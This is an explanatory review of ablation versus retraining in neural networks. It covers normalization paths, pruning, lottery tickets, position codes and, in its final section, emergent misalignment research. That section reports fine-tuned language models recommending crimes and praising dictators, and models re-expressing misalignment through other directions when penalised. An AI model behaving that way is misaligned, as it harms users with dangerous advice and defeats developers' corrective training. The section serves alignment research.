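Tian used evidence this weak in an artificial task where the best possible accuracy can be calculated. With 0.09 switches per sequence, a predictor limited to nine positions can get about 55 percent right. A trained network with a nine-position receptive field and pooled normalization got about 97 percent, within 0.009 of the best accuracy possible using the whole sequence.

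Pfrommer, Ma and colleagues (2025) had already shown in *Spooky Action at a Distance* that normalization can carry information beyond the receptive field. They gave a network 600 random numbers and trained it to output each number's place in the sequence. Without normalization, it could do this only near the ends, where its filters reached the edge. With normalization pooled along the sequence, its average outputs rose steadily from one end to the other.

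### What leaves with the blocks

Tian's full network has 19 normalization layers, two in each block and one just before the output. Knocking out the eight long-range blocks removes 16 of these layers, so besides shortening the receptive field, it cuts part of the path that carries the whole-sequence summary.

The three remaining normalization layers still pool over the sequence, but the weights around them were trained as part of the full network. A network trained with only one block learns to get the summary from its three normalization layers. Tian concludes that anyone who relies on the knock-out will credit the long-range blocks with much of the accuracy that normalization can provide without them.

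To test this, Tian trained networks that differed only in their normalization and ran both experiments on each. The table gives the drops in performance at an F_ST of 0.038.

| Normalization | Computes its averages over | Whole-sequence path after training | Knock-out cost | Retraining cost | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | No | 0.4249 | 0.3740 | 1.1 |
| Per position | Channels | No | 0.4371 | 0.3741 | 1.2 |
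| Batch | Examples and positions, then fixed after training | No | 0.4662 | 0.3687 | 1.3 |
| Instance | Positions | Yes | 0.4165 | 0.0424 | 9.8 |
| Group | Channels and positions | Yes | 0.4099 | 0.0452 | 9.1 |

During testing, batch normalization uses averages stored during training. These averages contain no information about the current input, so the path can't carry any, and the ratio is close to those of the networks that never had a path.

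Even without a shared path, knocking out blocks can reduce performance by a different amount than training without them. A retrained network adapts to the missing blocks, and the surviving parts of a knocked-out network may compensate through self-repair. Tian takes the ratios of 1.1 to 1.3 as the combined size of these ordinary effects. The task, data, seeds and convolutions are the same in every row, so the remaining factor of about eight must come from the normalization path.

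Capacity can't explain it either, because training without the long-range blocks reduces the network from 226,177 parameters to 26,497 with both group and per-position normalization. Tian also trained transformers on the artificial task. Attention already gives them access to the whole sequence, and pooling the normalization changed their accuracy by at most 0.0025.

### What the control leaves open

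The drop in performance from knock-out is similar in all five rows, because every knocked-out network ends up close to chance. The ratio changes almost entirely because the drop after retraining shrinks from about 0.37 to 0.04 when the path is open.

This weakens one step of Tian's argument. In the first three rows, a retrained network can't adapt much, because nine positions don't contain the missing information and the network has no other source for it. The low ratios therefore don't show how much adaptation would matter in a network with another source. The control is strong evidence that the gap depends on the normalization path, but it doesn't separate the knock-out damage caused by the 16 missing normalization layers from the damage caused by co-adaptation between the remaining weights and the missing blocks.

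One could separate these effects by keeping the long-range blocks but fixing the means and standard deviations in their 16 normalization layers at typical values. This would cut those layers' part of the path without shortening the receptive field. If accuracy fell sharply, the path through those layers would account for much of the damage.

### A false trend with difficulty

The knock-outs also gave a misleading answer about which tasks need the long-range blocks most. For this comparison, Tian removed only the six blocks with a spacing of 8 or more, leaving a receptive field of 33 positions. Raw drops in accuracy are hard to compare across difficulty levels, because a network that starts close to chance has little to lose. Tian therefore calculated the share of above-chance accuracy that survived:

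retention = (accuracy without the blocks − ½)/(full accuracy − ½).

On the easiest task, for example, the full network got 99.8 percent right and the network trained without the six blocks got 98.2 percent, so retention was 0.482/0.498, or 0.97.

| Method | Average retention | Easiest task | Hardest task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knock-out | 0.53 | 0.79 | 0.28 |
| Training without the blocks | 0.93 | 0.97 | 0.90 |

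Networks trained without the long-range blocks did almost as well at every difficulty level, though the knock-outs alone would lead one to conclude that harder tasks rely much more on the distant positions reached through those blocks. A plausible explanation is that harder tasks make a network depend more on the whole-sequence summary, so disrupting the summary does more damage.

### Differences between seeds

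The drop in performance from knocking out the blocks also varied more from seed to seed than the drop from training without them. On the real haplotypes, the standard deviations over three seeds were 0.0701 and 0.0105 respectively, a 6.7-fold difference. In the retention comparison, they were 0.157 and 0.019. This would be expected if each trained network divides the work differently between its blocks, as the two-unit network divided its weight between two units.

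The performance drop after retraining on real haplotypes, however, is the less certain of the two relative to its size, because its standard deviation of 0.0105 is more than half of the 0.0181 drop. If the drop were one standard deviation higher or lower, the ratio would be about 10 or 38 instead of 16.1. The three seeds support a gap of roughly an order of magnitude, but not a precise ratio.

### Checking for the path

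Tian recommends repeating the attribution with a network that computes its normalization averages separately at each position, which takes one additional training run. If the conclusion changes, the original result was partly due to the normalization path.

But the check can fail if a researcher repeats only the knock-out. In the control table, changing from group to per-position normalization raised the performance loss from knocking out the blocks only from 0.41 to 0.44, so they would have looked about equally important under either normalization. The performance loss from training without them rose from 0.05 to 0.37. A researcher who wants to detect the problem in a network like this one therefore needs to train the smaller network too.

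Tian considers retraining the better measure when a component contains normalization that spans the sequence and the extra training is feasible. But Tian argues that the two experiments measure different things, and that a knock-out is still the right choice for what it measures if removing the component removes nothing else.

### Where the effect is likely to matter

The whole-sequence summary is useful only when labels come in long runs. It can reveal that 60 percent of a sequence comes from one population, but not which 60 percent. A predictor that knows only this proportion does best by giving every position the majority label. With n switches per sequence, and n at least about 3, its accuracy is approximately

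½ + 0.4/√n,

or 63 percent with ten switches.

Tian tested this by changing how often the labels switch in the simulated genomes. At 0.29 switches per sequence, training without the long-range blocks reduced accuracy 8.3 times as much with per-position normalization as with pooled normalization. The factor fell to 3.1 at one switch, 1.7 at three and 1.3 at ten. The direct comparisons between knock-outs and retraining all used sequences with few switches, so the difference between their accuracy losses may also be much smaller in sequences with more switches.

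The networks were small, and the real data came from one chromosome and one pair of populations. Tian also tested Conv-TasNet, a published network for separating voices, but trained it on the artificial task instead of speech. Normalization had a similar effect there. Retraining without the long-range blocks lowered performance by 0.016 with the network's usual pooled normalization and by 0.332 with per-position normalization.

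Few published models of this kind seem to be affected. Tian read the source code of 13 models for labelling genomes, sleep stages, speakers and actions in video, and found that only two use normalization that pools over the current sequence after training. The papers alone were not a reliable guide, because one described a normalization layer that its code creates but never uses.

Pfrommer and colleagues found that such normalization also carries information past the receptive field in a widely used type of robot planner, although its designers relied on a limited receptive field to combine short stretches of movement. Buglakova, Archit and colleagues (2025), in *Tiling artifacts and trade-offs of feature normalization*, studied networks that outline cells and tissue in microscope images too large to process at once. With instance normalization, the prediction for each pixel depends on everything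 in its tile, so overlapping tiles give conflicting predictions for the same pixels. Knock-outs could mislead in these networks too, but a tile with many objects is more like a sequence with many switches, and its average would reveal less about any one pixel.

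## Pruned filters, layers and position codes

Engineers often prune a trained network, removing parts to make it smaller and reduce the compute it needs. After a little more training, the pruned network may perform almost as well as before. Even then, a network trained without those parts from the start could do better or worse than the pruned one. Researchers have compared the two kinds of network for filters in image classifiers and for layers and position codes in language models. Position codes are the clearest case of a component that helps a network learn but that the network can later do without.

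### What recovery training measures

Recovery training starts from the damaged network. If L(t) is the network's loss after t steps of further training, then

remaining gap = L(t) − L(intact network).

At t = 0, this gap is K, the drop in performance from knocking the part out. With more training, the gap may approach R, the drop from training without the part from the start. It may not, because the inherited weights can keep the network in a poor solution or give it an advantage that training from scratch never matches. How fast the gap closes shows how easily the rest of the network can learn to do what the missing part did. Neither K nor R measures this, because K allows no learning and R starts from random weights.

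In the two-unit network, suppose a researcher removes the first unit and trains the remaining unit's weight by gradient descent with a learning rate of 0.1. Each step reduces the error by a fifth, so ten steps cut the loss to 1.2 percent of its starting value. For the weights (1/2, 1/2), (1, 0) and (2, −1), the loss falls from 0.25, 1 and 4 to 0.003, 0.012 and 0.046. With more steps, all three losses approach 0, the loss of a network trained with one unit.

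Recovery training needs a control in which the intact network gets the same number of extra training steps, since that network might also improve.

### Filters

Meyes, Lu and colleagues (2019), in *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks*, damaged VGG-19, a convolutional network trained on ImageNet. They found the two layers where knocking out filters did the most harm, zeroed a quarter of the filters in one of them, and retrained the network with the earlier layers frozen. After one pass through the training images, top-5 accuracy (how often the right class is among the network's five best guesses) was within 1 point of its original value. In one of the two layers, the initial damage varied by up to 30 points depending on which filters they zeroed, but this made little difference to the recovery.

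They then repeated the cycle, zeroing a random quarter of the layer's filters each time, until about 80 percent were gone. Accuracy still returned to within 4 points of the original, so the loss right after the knock-outs was much larger than the lasting loss. But the surviving filters had trained alongside the others, and the later layers had learned to use the full set, so a network trained with a fifth of the filters from the start might have done worse.

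Liu, Sun and colleagues (2018) tested this in *Rethinking the Value of Network Pruning* for six methods that prune filters or larger parts and one that prunes single weights. They gave each pruned architecture new random weights and trained it with about as much computation as the large network had needed, though on ImageNet they at most doubled the number of passes through the data. The table gives accuracy in percent.

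| Network and dataset | Part removed | Intact | Pruned, then fine-tuned | Trained from scratch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-19, CIFAR-10 | 70% of filters | 93.53 | 93.60 | 93.81 |
| VGG-11, ImageNet | 50% of filters | 70.84 | 68.62 | 71.18 |
| ResNet-34, ImageNet | Some filters in each layer group | 73.31 | 72.29 | 72.91 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 60% of single weights | 76.15 | 76.09 | 74.91 |

When filters were removed, networks trained from scratch without them did at least as well as the pruned networks and about as well as the intact ones, so the intact networks had more filters than they needed. Heavier pruning did lower accuracy. A version of VGG-16 that needed only a fifteenth of the computation lost about 11.6 percentage points of accuracy, whether it was pruned or trained from scratch.

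The large network could still be useful for deciding how many filters each layer should have. One method removed 60 percent of VGG-16's filters overall, keeping all 128 in the fourth layer but only about 48 of 512 in the eleventh. When trained from scratch, architectures found this way matched the accuracy of evenly thinned ones that had five times as many parameters. In some ResNets and DenseNets, pruning thinned the layers almost evenly and gave no such advantage.

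Later studies challenged the claim that inherited weights are worthless. Liu and colleagues had fine-tuned their pruned ImageNet networks for 20 passes through the training data at a low learning rate. *Dynamical Isometry* (2021) reports that a pruned ResNet-34 does better than one trained from scratch when fine-tuned for 90 passes with a suitable learning-rate schedule. Some of that gain may come from the extra training, since 90 passes is as long as Liu and colleagues' standard training run on ImageNet. *A Framework for Neural Network Pruning Using Gibbs Distributions* (2020) describes several newer pruning methods that also beat training from scratch. However, a pruned network's advantage over one trained from scratch does not show that the network needed the missing filters.

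### Lottery tickets

Training from scratch worked less well when the missing parts were single weights. The ResNet-50 above was 1.2 points less accurate when trained from scratch than when pruned and fine-tuned. Frankle and Carbin's lottery ticket hypothesis of 2019 suggests that the starting weights are part of the reason. They trained a network, removed many of its weights, reset the rest to their values from before training, and trained again. The pruned network did well with its original starting weights but worse with new random ones. They called the surviving connections and their starting weights a "winning ticket".

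This seems to conflict with Liu and colleagues' finding that random starting weights are good enough. They traced the conflict to the learning rate, which Frankle and Carbin had mostly set much lower. They tested both rates on a ResNet-50 trained on CIFAR-10, with 80 percent of its weights removed. At an initial rate of 0.01, accuracy was 90.9 percent from the original starting weights and 89.7 percent from new ones. At 0.1, the figures were 91.8 and 91.7 percent. The original weights helped only at the lower rate, where accuracy was worse with either set of weights. When Liu and colleagues removed filters instead of single weights, the original starting weights didn't help at either rate.

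A plausible explanation is that larger steps move the weights far from their starting values. At low learning rates, a sparse network's loss can depend on those starting values, and averaging the loss of retrained networks over seeds hides this dependence. A winning ticket is also unrepresentative of networks trained without the missing connections, because researchers used a fully trained network to choose which connections to keep.

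### Attention heads whose removal helps

Nguyen, Bair and Kolter (2026) recount in *Can Capability Enhancement Be Localized?* that two 2019 studies, one by Michel and colleagues and one by Voita and colleagues, showed that many attention heads can be pruned after training with little effect on overall performance. Nguyen and colleagues looked for heads whose removal improves performance. They used three language models of about 3 billion parameters each and four tasks covering arithmetic, programming and language understanding. For each model and task, they zeroed each head in turn and kept the ten whose removal helped most. They tried all 175 combinations of one, two or three of these heads and tested the best combination on new questions.

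Removing the chosen heads raised SmolLM3's accuracy on arithmetic from 70.4 to 83.5 percent. All 12 pairs of model and task improved, by between 1.3 and 13.1 points. Testing on new questions reduces the risk that a combination of heads looked good only by luck, but the smallest gains are still uncertain. Qwen2.5's 1.4-point gain on arithmetic, for example, is a net increase of 14 correct answers out of 1,000.

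Nguyen and colleagues suggest that such heads can arise when tasks conflict. Suppose one task requires a network to ignore an input that is always +1 or −1, and another requires it to multiply the same input by 2. If the network has to use one multiplier for both tasks, the best value is 1, which gives a squared error of 1 on each. Removing the head that carries this input changes the multiplier to 0, which lowers the error on the first task to 0 and raises the error on the second to 4.

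They proved that in a simplified attention model, gradient descent concentrates the conflicting signal in particular heads, so removing one of those heads can help one task and harm the other. They do not claim that this explains the gains in the language models. If it does, training without the head would probably not produce the same gain, because a model trained on the same mixture of tasks would have to make the same compromise in its other heads.

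### Deep layers

Gromov, Tirumala and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers*, removed blocks of consecutive layers from language models with 2.7 to 70 billion parameters. To choose a block, they measured how much it changed the direction of the residual stream:

d = (1/π) arccos(x·y / (|x||y|)).

Here x is the stream before the block and y is the stream after it, both at the last token of a text. If d is close to 0, removing the block barely changes the next layer's input. The most similar pairs of x and y were usually deep in the network, but the final layer changed the stream a lot and had to stay.

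After removing a block, they "healed" the model by training a small set of added weights on 164 or 328 million tokens. They tested it on MMLU, a four-choice test of general knowledge. Accuracy stayed fairly level until they removed about 20 percent of the layers in Qwen models, 25 percent in Phi-2, 35 percent in Mistral-7B and 45 to 55 percent in Llama-2 models. Beyond that point, accuracy dropped abruptly to chance.

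Healing improved MMLU accuracy only modestly but made a large difference to text prediction. Without healing, the loss jumped to the level of random guessing at about the point where MMLU accuracy collapsed, whereas with healing it rose slowly and steadily as more layers were removed. Removing any layers also harmed performance on mathematical word problems and on a test of choosing sensible endings for passages, even though MMLU results alone would suggest that half of Llama-2's layers do almost nothing.

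Gromov and colleagues suggest either that training makes poor use of the deeper layers or that the shallow layers store most of the knowledge. *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (2025) provides some evidence for the first explanation. Nearly all layers affected the next prediction, but those in the second half depended very little on one another's outputs. The study also fitted linear maps between the layers of a shallow model and those of a separately trained deeper one. Layers at similar relative depths matched best, as if the deeper model had spread the same computation over more layers. A shallower model trained from scratch might therefore perform much of the same computation.

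Which layers a model can lose depends on the task. In *Large Language Models Are Overparameterized Text Encoders*, Thennal D K, Fischer and Biemann (2024) adapted language models to represent texts as vectors for comparing their meanings. They removed the last layers and trained the rest for 1,000 steps. Removing up to 30 percent of the layers did almost no harm, and removing 80 percent lowered their best model's score from 64.9 to 59.8. They suggest that the final layers mainly turn the representation into a prediction of the next token, which this task doesn't require.

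### Half a language model, pruned or trained from scratch

*Small LLMs* (Xu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) compared pruned language models with models of the same shape trained from scratch. The team trained an 8-billion-parameter model with the Llama-3.1 architecture on 200 billion tokens, pruned it to about 4.5 billion parameters in several ways, and trained each pruned model on another 50 billion tokens. The models trained from scratch got either the same 50 billion tokens or all 250 billion. The table gives perplexity on WikiText-2, where the unpruned model scored 9.0.

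| Part removed | Right after pruning | After recovery on 50 billion tokens | From scratch, 50 billion tokens | From scratch, 250 billion tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 of 32 layers | 364 | 9.41 | 10.77 | 9.01 |
| Dimensions of the residual stream and MLP units | 36,762 | 9.01 | 11.17 | 8.69 |
| Attention heads and MLP units | 57 | 7.97 | 11.34 | 8.82 |
| Half of the single weights | 15 | 8.37 | 10.66 | 8.57 |

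Removing half the layers raised the loss by 3.70, and recovery training reduced that increase to 0.04. The 16-layer model trained from scratch on 250 billion tokens had almost the same loss as the intact model, and some of the smaller models had a lower perplexity. But the intact model had trained on only 200 billion tokens and would probably have improved with 50 billion more, so these figures understate how useful the missing layers are. On eight tests of knowledge and reasoning, the intact model averaged 68.6 percent, the recovered 16-layer model 64.4 percent and the one trained from scratch 66.2 percent.

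The initial damage was a poor guide to recovery. Removing dimensions and MLP units left the model with a perplexity a hundred times higher than removing layers did, but that model recovered better. In the two-unit example, by contrast, greater initial damage meant slower recovery.

When each model was trained on 50 billion tokens, the pruned models beat the ones trained from scratch, so their inherited weights gave them an advantage. It shrank as Xu and colleagues removed more layers. With only 2 of the 32 layers left, perplexity was 25.5 after pruning and recovery and 25.2 after training from scratch.

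When the models trained from scratch got all 250 billion tokens, the result depended on the pruning method. Xu and colleagues conclude that extra training can make up for the head start from coarse pruning, but not for the one from removing single weights. The model that lost attention heads and MLP units doesn't fit this conclusion, because its pruning was coarse and it still had the largest lead in perplexity over its counterpart trained from scratch.

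The length of recovery matters too. After 250 billion tokens of recovery training, or 450 billion in total, the 16-layer pruned model reached a perplexity of 8.16. The model trained from scratch on 500 billion tokens reached a worse 8.46, although the two were about equally accurate on the eight tests. Xu and colleagues did not measure how much results vary between runs, so the smaller differences may be due to chance. Still, the results show that a 4.5-billion-parameter model, whether pruned or trained from scratch, can come close to the 8-billion-parameter one after training on tens or hundreds of billions of tokens.

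### Position codes

An attention head compares queries with keys, and this comparison alone takes no account of where the tokens are. Most current language models therefore use rotary position codes, which rotate each query and key by angles proportional to the token's position. The score between the token at position i and an earlier one at position j is then

score = q·(Rʲ⁻ⁱk)/√d,

where q is the query, k the key, R the rotation for one position and d the length of the key vector. The score now depends on the distance between the tokens. The rotations contain no learned weights, so removing them doesn't make the model smaller. This avoids the problem of reduced capacity that complicates the comparisons for filters and layers.

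A model can learn to work without position codes because each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, which lets attention layers infer positions. In *Extending the Context of Pretrained LLMs by Dropping Their Positional Embeddings*, Gelberg, Eguchi and colleagues (2025) trained models with about 500 million parameters on 16 billion tokens and removed the codes at different times.

| When the codes were removed | Final perplexity |
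|---|---|
| Before training | 23.77 |
| After 8,000 of 16,000 steps | 22.42 |
| After 14,000 steps | 21.73 |
| Never | 21.72 |

Training without the codes raised the loss by 0.09. Removing them for only the last eighth of training raised it by less than 0.001.

This method, called DroPE, also worked on existing models. SmolLM-360M had trained on 600 billion tokens with position codes. After the codes were removed, it regained more than 95 percent of its performance on six standard tests with less than 5 billion tokens of recovery training. After the longest recovery run, 120 billion tokens, it slightly exceeded its original performance.

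Gelberg and colleagues explain why position codes help early in training. If a text repeats a single token and there are no position codes, all the keys are identical, so a head that can see i tokens gives each of them 1/i of its attention, whatever its query and key weights are. The gradient for those weights is therefore zero, and the head can't learn to prefer, say, the previous token. With the codes, the keys differ by position from the first training step.

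Real texts contain different tokens, but the tokens' vectors are nearly the same at the start of training. Gelberg and colleagues proved that attention is then nearly uniform in every layer of a model without position codes, and that the gradients that would make attention depend on position are small. They also measured these gradients at the start of training for two common patterns, attention to the current token and attention to the previous one. The gradients for both patterns were smaller without the codes, especially in the deeper layers.

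Like the rats' motor cortex, the codes seem to matter mainly for learning. But the rats needed no practice after the lesion, whereas the models trained on billions of tokens after losing the codes. In that training, they could have learned to infer positions from the order in which tokens become visible. The models may therefore still depend on position information as much as before, but no longer get it from the codes.

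The size of the benefit is also uncertain. The recovery phase used a peak learning rate of 0.001, versus 0.0003 in the main runs, which may have helped the models that lost their codes late. Giving a model that never had codes the same late increase in learning rate would test this. The models without codes might also catch up in a longer run, in which case the 0.09 difference would reflect slower learning rather than a lasting deficit.

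Removing the codes helps on texts longer than those used in training, where tokens can be further apart and the rotations take values that the heads did not receive in training. Gelberg and colleagues trained models on texts of 1,024 tokens, then hid several numbers in texts twice as long. When asked for one of the numbers, the model with codes never found it, despite having the lowest perplexity on texts of normal length. The model trained without codes succeeded 36.2 percent of the time, and the model whose codes were removed late succeeded 41.6 percent of the time. When asked for several numbers, the three models scored 0, 9.2 and 28.0 percent, in that order. The researchers also adjusted how sharply the late-removal model focuses its attention on long texts, which may account for part of its lead.

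## Misalignment directions removed during or after fine-tuning

Researchers have also tried both experiments on directions in activation space that contribute to emergent misalignment, an unwanted behaviour. In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, Nadaf (2026) found that removing a few of these directions from a finished model eliminated about a third of its misalignment, while removing the same directions throughout fine-tuning eliminated all of it. In Tian's network, by contrast, the knock-out had by far the larger effect.

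### Bad advice on one topic, bad behaviour on many

Betley and colleagues discovered emergent misalignment in 2025 by fine-tuning language models on insecure code. Nadaf recounts that 6,000 examples were enough to make a model praise dictators and recommend crimes when asked questions unrelated to code. The effect largely disappeared when the training data presented the same code as material for a security course, so the code alone can't explain it.

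OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025) explains the effect through "personas". A language model learns from its training text to act like different types of people, some of them careless or misleading. Fine-tuning on wrong answers in one area can strengthen such a persona, which then affects answers in other areas.

Researchers usually measure misalignment by having another language model score each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. They typically count an answer as misaligned if it scores below 30 for alignment and at least 50 for coherence; the coherence threshold excludes gibberish. The rate of misaligned answers depends heavily on the questions, so rates from different studies are hard to compare. Betley and colleagues found a rate of 20 percent on eight selected questions but only 6 percent on a set of 48.

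### Finding a direction and projecting it out

The usual way to estimate a misalignment direction is to subtract one average from another:

v = (average activation on misaligned answers) − (average activation on aligned answers).

Dividing v by its length gives a unit vector d. In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, Haseeb and Tahir (2026) computed this direction from 50 pairs of answers, with both answers in a pair responding to the same question. They caution that the direction may also reflect differences in content or style.

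Projecting the direction d out of an activation vector h leaves h − (h·d)d, as before. For example, if h is (3, 4) and d is (0.8, 0.6), then h·d is 4.8 and the result is (−0.84, 1.12), which has no component along d. Both units change, whereas a single-unit knock-out changes only one. Researchers remove several perpendicular directions by subtracting the component along each.

Steering instead adds or subtracts a fixed amount of the direction, whatever h is. In this example, subtracting 4d leaves a component of 0.8, and subtracting 6d leaves −1.2. Steering can therefore remove too little of the component or reverse its sign, whereas projection always sets it to zero.

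### Removing a direction from the finished model

Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment*, found that a direction from one misaligned fine-tuned model could also be used to suppress misalignment in models fine-tuned with other configurations, which suggests that the models had learned similar representations. Syed (2026), in *Actionable Activation Directions for Detecting and Mitigating Emergent Misalignment Across Language Model Families*, reports that these models were from the Qwen2.5 family.

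Drake and Eberstadt (2026), in *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, found less transfer. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B on bad medical advice, and 21.4 percent of its answers to general questions were misaligned. Projecting out the model's own misalignment direction in the most effective group of layers reduced this to 9.8 percent. Doing so in all layers reduced it to 3.1 percent but made the answers less coherent. Projecting out a random direction, or one from a model fine-tuned on insecure code, had almost no effect.

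The code and medical directions had a cosine similarity of 0.27, after correcting for activations varying more along some directions than others. Directions from different seeds of the code model had similarities of 0.75 to 0.84. The two kinds of bad data therefore seem to strengthen partly different directions, though the models also differed in how they were fine-tuned.

Syed tried moving directions between model families, using four models with 1 to 3 billion parameters, each fine-tuned on insecure code. Syed counted how many answers to 115 non-coding questions contained code, a narrower symptom than harmful advice. Subtracting Qwen's own direction lowered the count from 70 to 32. Some directions translated from other families also lowered the count a lot, but random directions did too, so those reductions don't show that the families share a misalignment direction.

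Haseeb and Tahir looked for the attention heads responsible for the misalignment direction in three 3-billion-parameter models, fine-tuned on bad medical, financial and sports advice respectively. In each model, they replaced the outputs of the five highest-ranked heads with their outputs from before fine-tuning. On a test of only nine questions, the share of misaligned answers fell from 38.9 to 22.9 percent in the medical model, from 50.7 to 12.5 percent in the financial model and from 41.7 to 11.1 percent in the sports model. Replacing random heads from the same layers had a much smaller effect. Three of the five heads were the same in every model.

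### Removing directions during fine-tuning

Casademunt and colleagues (2025) introduced concept ablation fine-tuning, which projects chosen directions out of a model's activations during fine-tuning. They found candidate directions with principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which activations vary most, and with a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that describes each activation as a combination of a few features from a large set. Drake and Eberstadt report that the version using principal component analysis reduced misalignment from insecure code about tenfold in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B and about sixfold in Mistral-Small-24B.

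Casademunt and colleagues tested the models without the projection, so the low rates reflect what the models had learned, not an intervention that was still suppressing the behaviour. During fine-tuning, later layers never receive a change along a projected direction, so the change can't affect the loss, and gradient descent doesn't push the model to strengthen that direction.

Nadaf extracted directions from Qwen2.5-14B's activations before any harmful fine-tuning. The model read the same answers after an instruction describing the speaker as reckless and after one describing the speaker as careful. Because the answers were identical, differences in the activations reflected how the speaker was described. Nadaf then fine-tuned the model on bad advice while projecting out the directions along which the activations differed most.

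Misaligned answers fell from 27.7 to 0.0 percent across three seeds and 2,100 answers. Removing the same number of random directions left the rate at 27.5 percent. When Nadaf instead projected the original directions out of a model already fine-tuned on bad advice, misalignment fell by 36 percent (confidence interval about 17 to 52 percent).

The knock-out shows that the finished model uses these directions to produce some of its misaligned answers. The experiment during fine-tuning tests whether the behaviour forms when the directions are unavailable. The results may differ because a model fine-tuned with the directions available also develops other ways to produce misaligned answers, which the knock-out leaves intact. Or the projection may be less effective on a finished model. Nadaf's measurements can't distinguish these explanations.

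A third possibility is that the projection stopped the model from learning the bad advice at all. A score for how well the model gave the bad advice it was trained on fell from 0.902 to 0.000. Nadaf calculated this score from the same alignment ratings as the main result, so anything that made all answers look better would lower it. Nadaf also didn't test the model's general abilities. The result shows that broad misalignment did not form, but it doesn't show that the projection removed only what makes bad advice spread to other topics.

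Blocking changes to the weights had almost no effect. Nadaf removed the part of the gradient that would make two kinds of weight matrix write more strongly along the directions, and the model still gave 26.6 percent misaligned answers, compared with 26.7 percent without this restriction. Projecting the directions out of the activations probably worked when this did not because the restricted weights could still write along those directions when their inputs changed, and later layers could still respond. However, the two experiments also trained different sets of weights.

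### Supplying the direction during fine-tuning

Chen, Arditi and colleagues took the opposite approach in *Persona Vectors* (2025). Their method, preventative steering, adds the unwanted direction to the activations during fine-tuning and stops adding it afterwards. Because the added direction already produces the persona during training, there is less need for the weights to change to produce it.

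*Less Sycophancy, Stronger Refusal?* (2026) gives a simple equation for this. Let a₀ be the model's initial activation along the direction, t the value that best fits the training data, and β the amount the researcher adds. If w is the weight on fitting the data and ρ is the resistance to change, the model learns to produce

a = (w(t − β) + ρa₀)/(w + ρ).

Suppose a₀ is 0, t is 4, and w and ρ are both 1. Without steering, the model learns to produce 2. If the researcher adds 4 during training, the model learns to produce 0, and 0 remains when the steering stops.

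Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2025), in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, tested the method on Qwen2.5-7B with four harmful datasets. They estimated an "evil" direction by comparing answers under an evil system prompt with answers under a helpful one. The table gives the percentage of misaligned answers to general questions and to questions on the topic of the training data.

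| Training data | General, ordinary | General, steered | Same topic, ordinary | Same topic, steered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 4.0 | 0.1 | 51.6 | 51.3 |
| Legal | 25.3 | 1.0 | 22.7 | 3.9 |
| Medical | 19.8 | 0.2 | 51.7 | 29.7 |
| Security | 26.3 | 1.8 | 16.8 | 6.2 |

Misalignment on general questions fell by an average of 96.6 percent. On code, the steered model learned the harmful task almost as well as the ordinary model did, so preventing misalignment from spreading doesn't have to prevent the narrow behaviour. On the other three topics, the steered model learned much less of the narrow behaviour. Each figure comes from a single training run.

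Preventative steering did little or no harm when Kaczér and colleagues fine-tuned models on harmless examples. Accuracy on questions in Faroese was 48.8 percent with steering and 41.6 percent without it. But steering did much more harm in reinforcement learning, where a model learns from scores on its own answers. Ordinary training raised a 3-billion-parameter model's accuracy on mathematics from 66.3 to 90.7 percent, while training with strong steering lowered it to 38.3 percent. A plausible reason is that the added direction spoiled the answers the model was learning from.

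Chen and Arditi recommended steering during training because it preserved accuracy on MMLU, the general knowledge test. Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, tested this with two other traits, sycophancy and hallucination, in three models. MMLU accuracy changed by less than 2 points in the two Qwen models and ranged from 58.0 to 62.9 percent in Llama-3.1-8B, depending on the trait and the steering strength. The answers stayed coherent, but steering only partly suppressed the traits. Trait scores were 89 to 100 percent after fine-tuning without steering and 28 to 95 percent with the strongest steering.

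Tang and colleagues subtracted the directions while the original models answered questions. This brought trait scores below 6 percent, but in one case coherence fell to 40 percent. The original models had much lower trait scores to begin with, so the results don't show which method works better on the same fine-tuned model.

### When misalignment comes back

Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026), in *BLOCK-EM*, used a penalty during training instead of a projection. They compared Llama-3.1-8B before and after harmful fine-tuning and chose 20 sparse-autoencoder features that could both cause and reduce misalignment. They then fine-tuned the original model again with

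total loss = fine-tuning loss + λ × average of Σ max(0, z − z₀)²,

where z is a feature's activation and z₀ is its value in the original model on the same text. The penalty applies only when a feature moves in the harmful direction, so for features that fall with misalignment, the subtraction is reversed.

After one pass of fine-tuning on bad financial advice, a strong penalty on one layer reduced misaligned answers from 40 to 2.8 percent, though 12 percent of answers were incoherent. Combining the penalty with freezing the layers after it reduced misalignment from 38 to 3 percent with little extra incoherence, and the model still learned to give bad financial advice. But with more passes through the data, misalignment gradually returned, even under strong penalties.

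Ustaomeroglu and Qu investigated how the misalignment returned. It still returned when they froze the later layers, so those layers didn't need to learn a way around the penalty. It disappeared when they replaced the penalised layer's activations with the original model's while the model wrote its answers, so the harmful signal was still passing through that layer. They then searched again and found other features there that could control the behaviour, and penalising both sets kept misalignment lower. The model had most likely learned to use directions that the first penalty didn't cover.

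Chen, Arditi and colleagues had a similar problem when they penalised a trait's direction. Nadaf reports that the model learned to represent the trait with other directions. The shift can also move to other layers. In *Mitigating Reasoning-Induced Misalignment via Safety-Direction Penalty* (2026), a penalty on layers 20 to 26 of a 3-billion-parameter model almost eliminated the shift in those layers, but later layers shifted about as much as without the penalty. In a 7-billion-parameter model, the shift disappeared in the later layers too.

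Misalignment did not return during a second pass through the data with Nadaf's projection. A projection prevents the model from using a direction, whereas a penalty only discourages its use. But Nadaf's model also seems not to have learned the bad advice, so it may have had little misalignment that could return through other directions.

Steering a model away from a misalignment direction during training can make it more misaligned. Drake and Eberstadt subtracted the misalignment direction while training a 7-billion-parameter model on bad medical advice. Misaligned answers rose from 24.2 to 49.7 percent, averaged over three seeds, while subtracting random directions didn't increase them. The equation for preventative steering predicts this. If β is −4 in the earlier example, the model learns to produce 4 instead of 2 because it has to make up for the subtraction.

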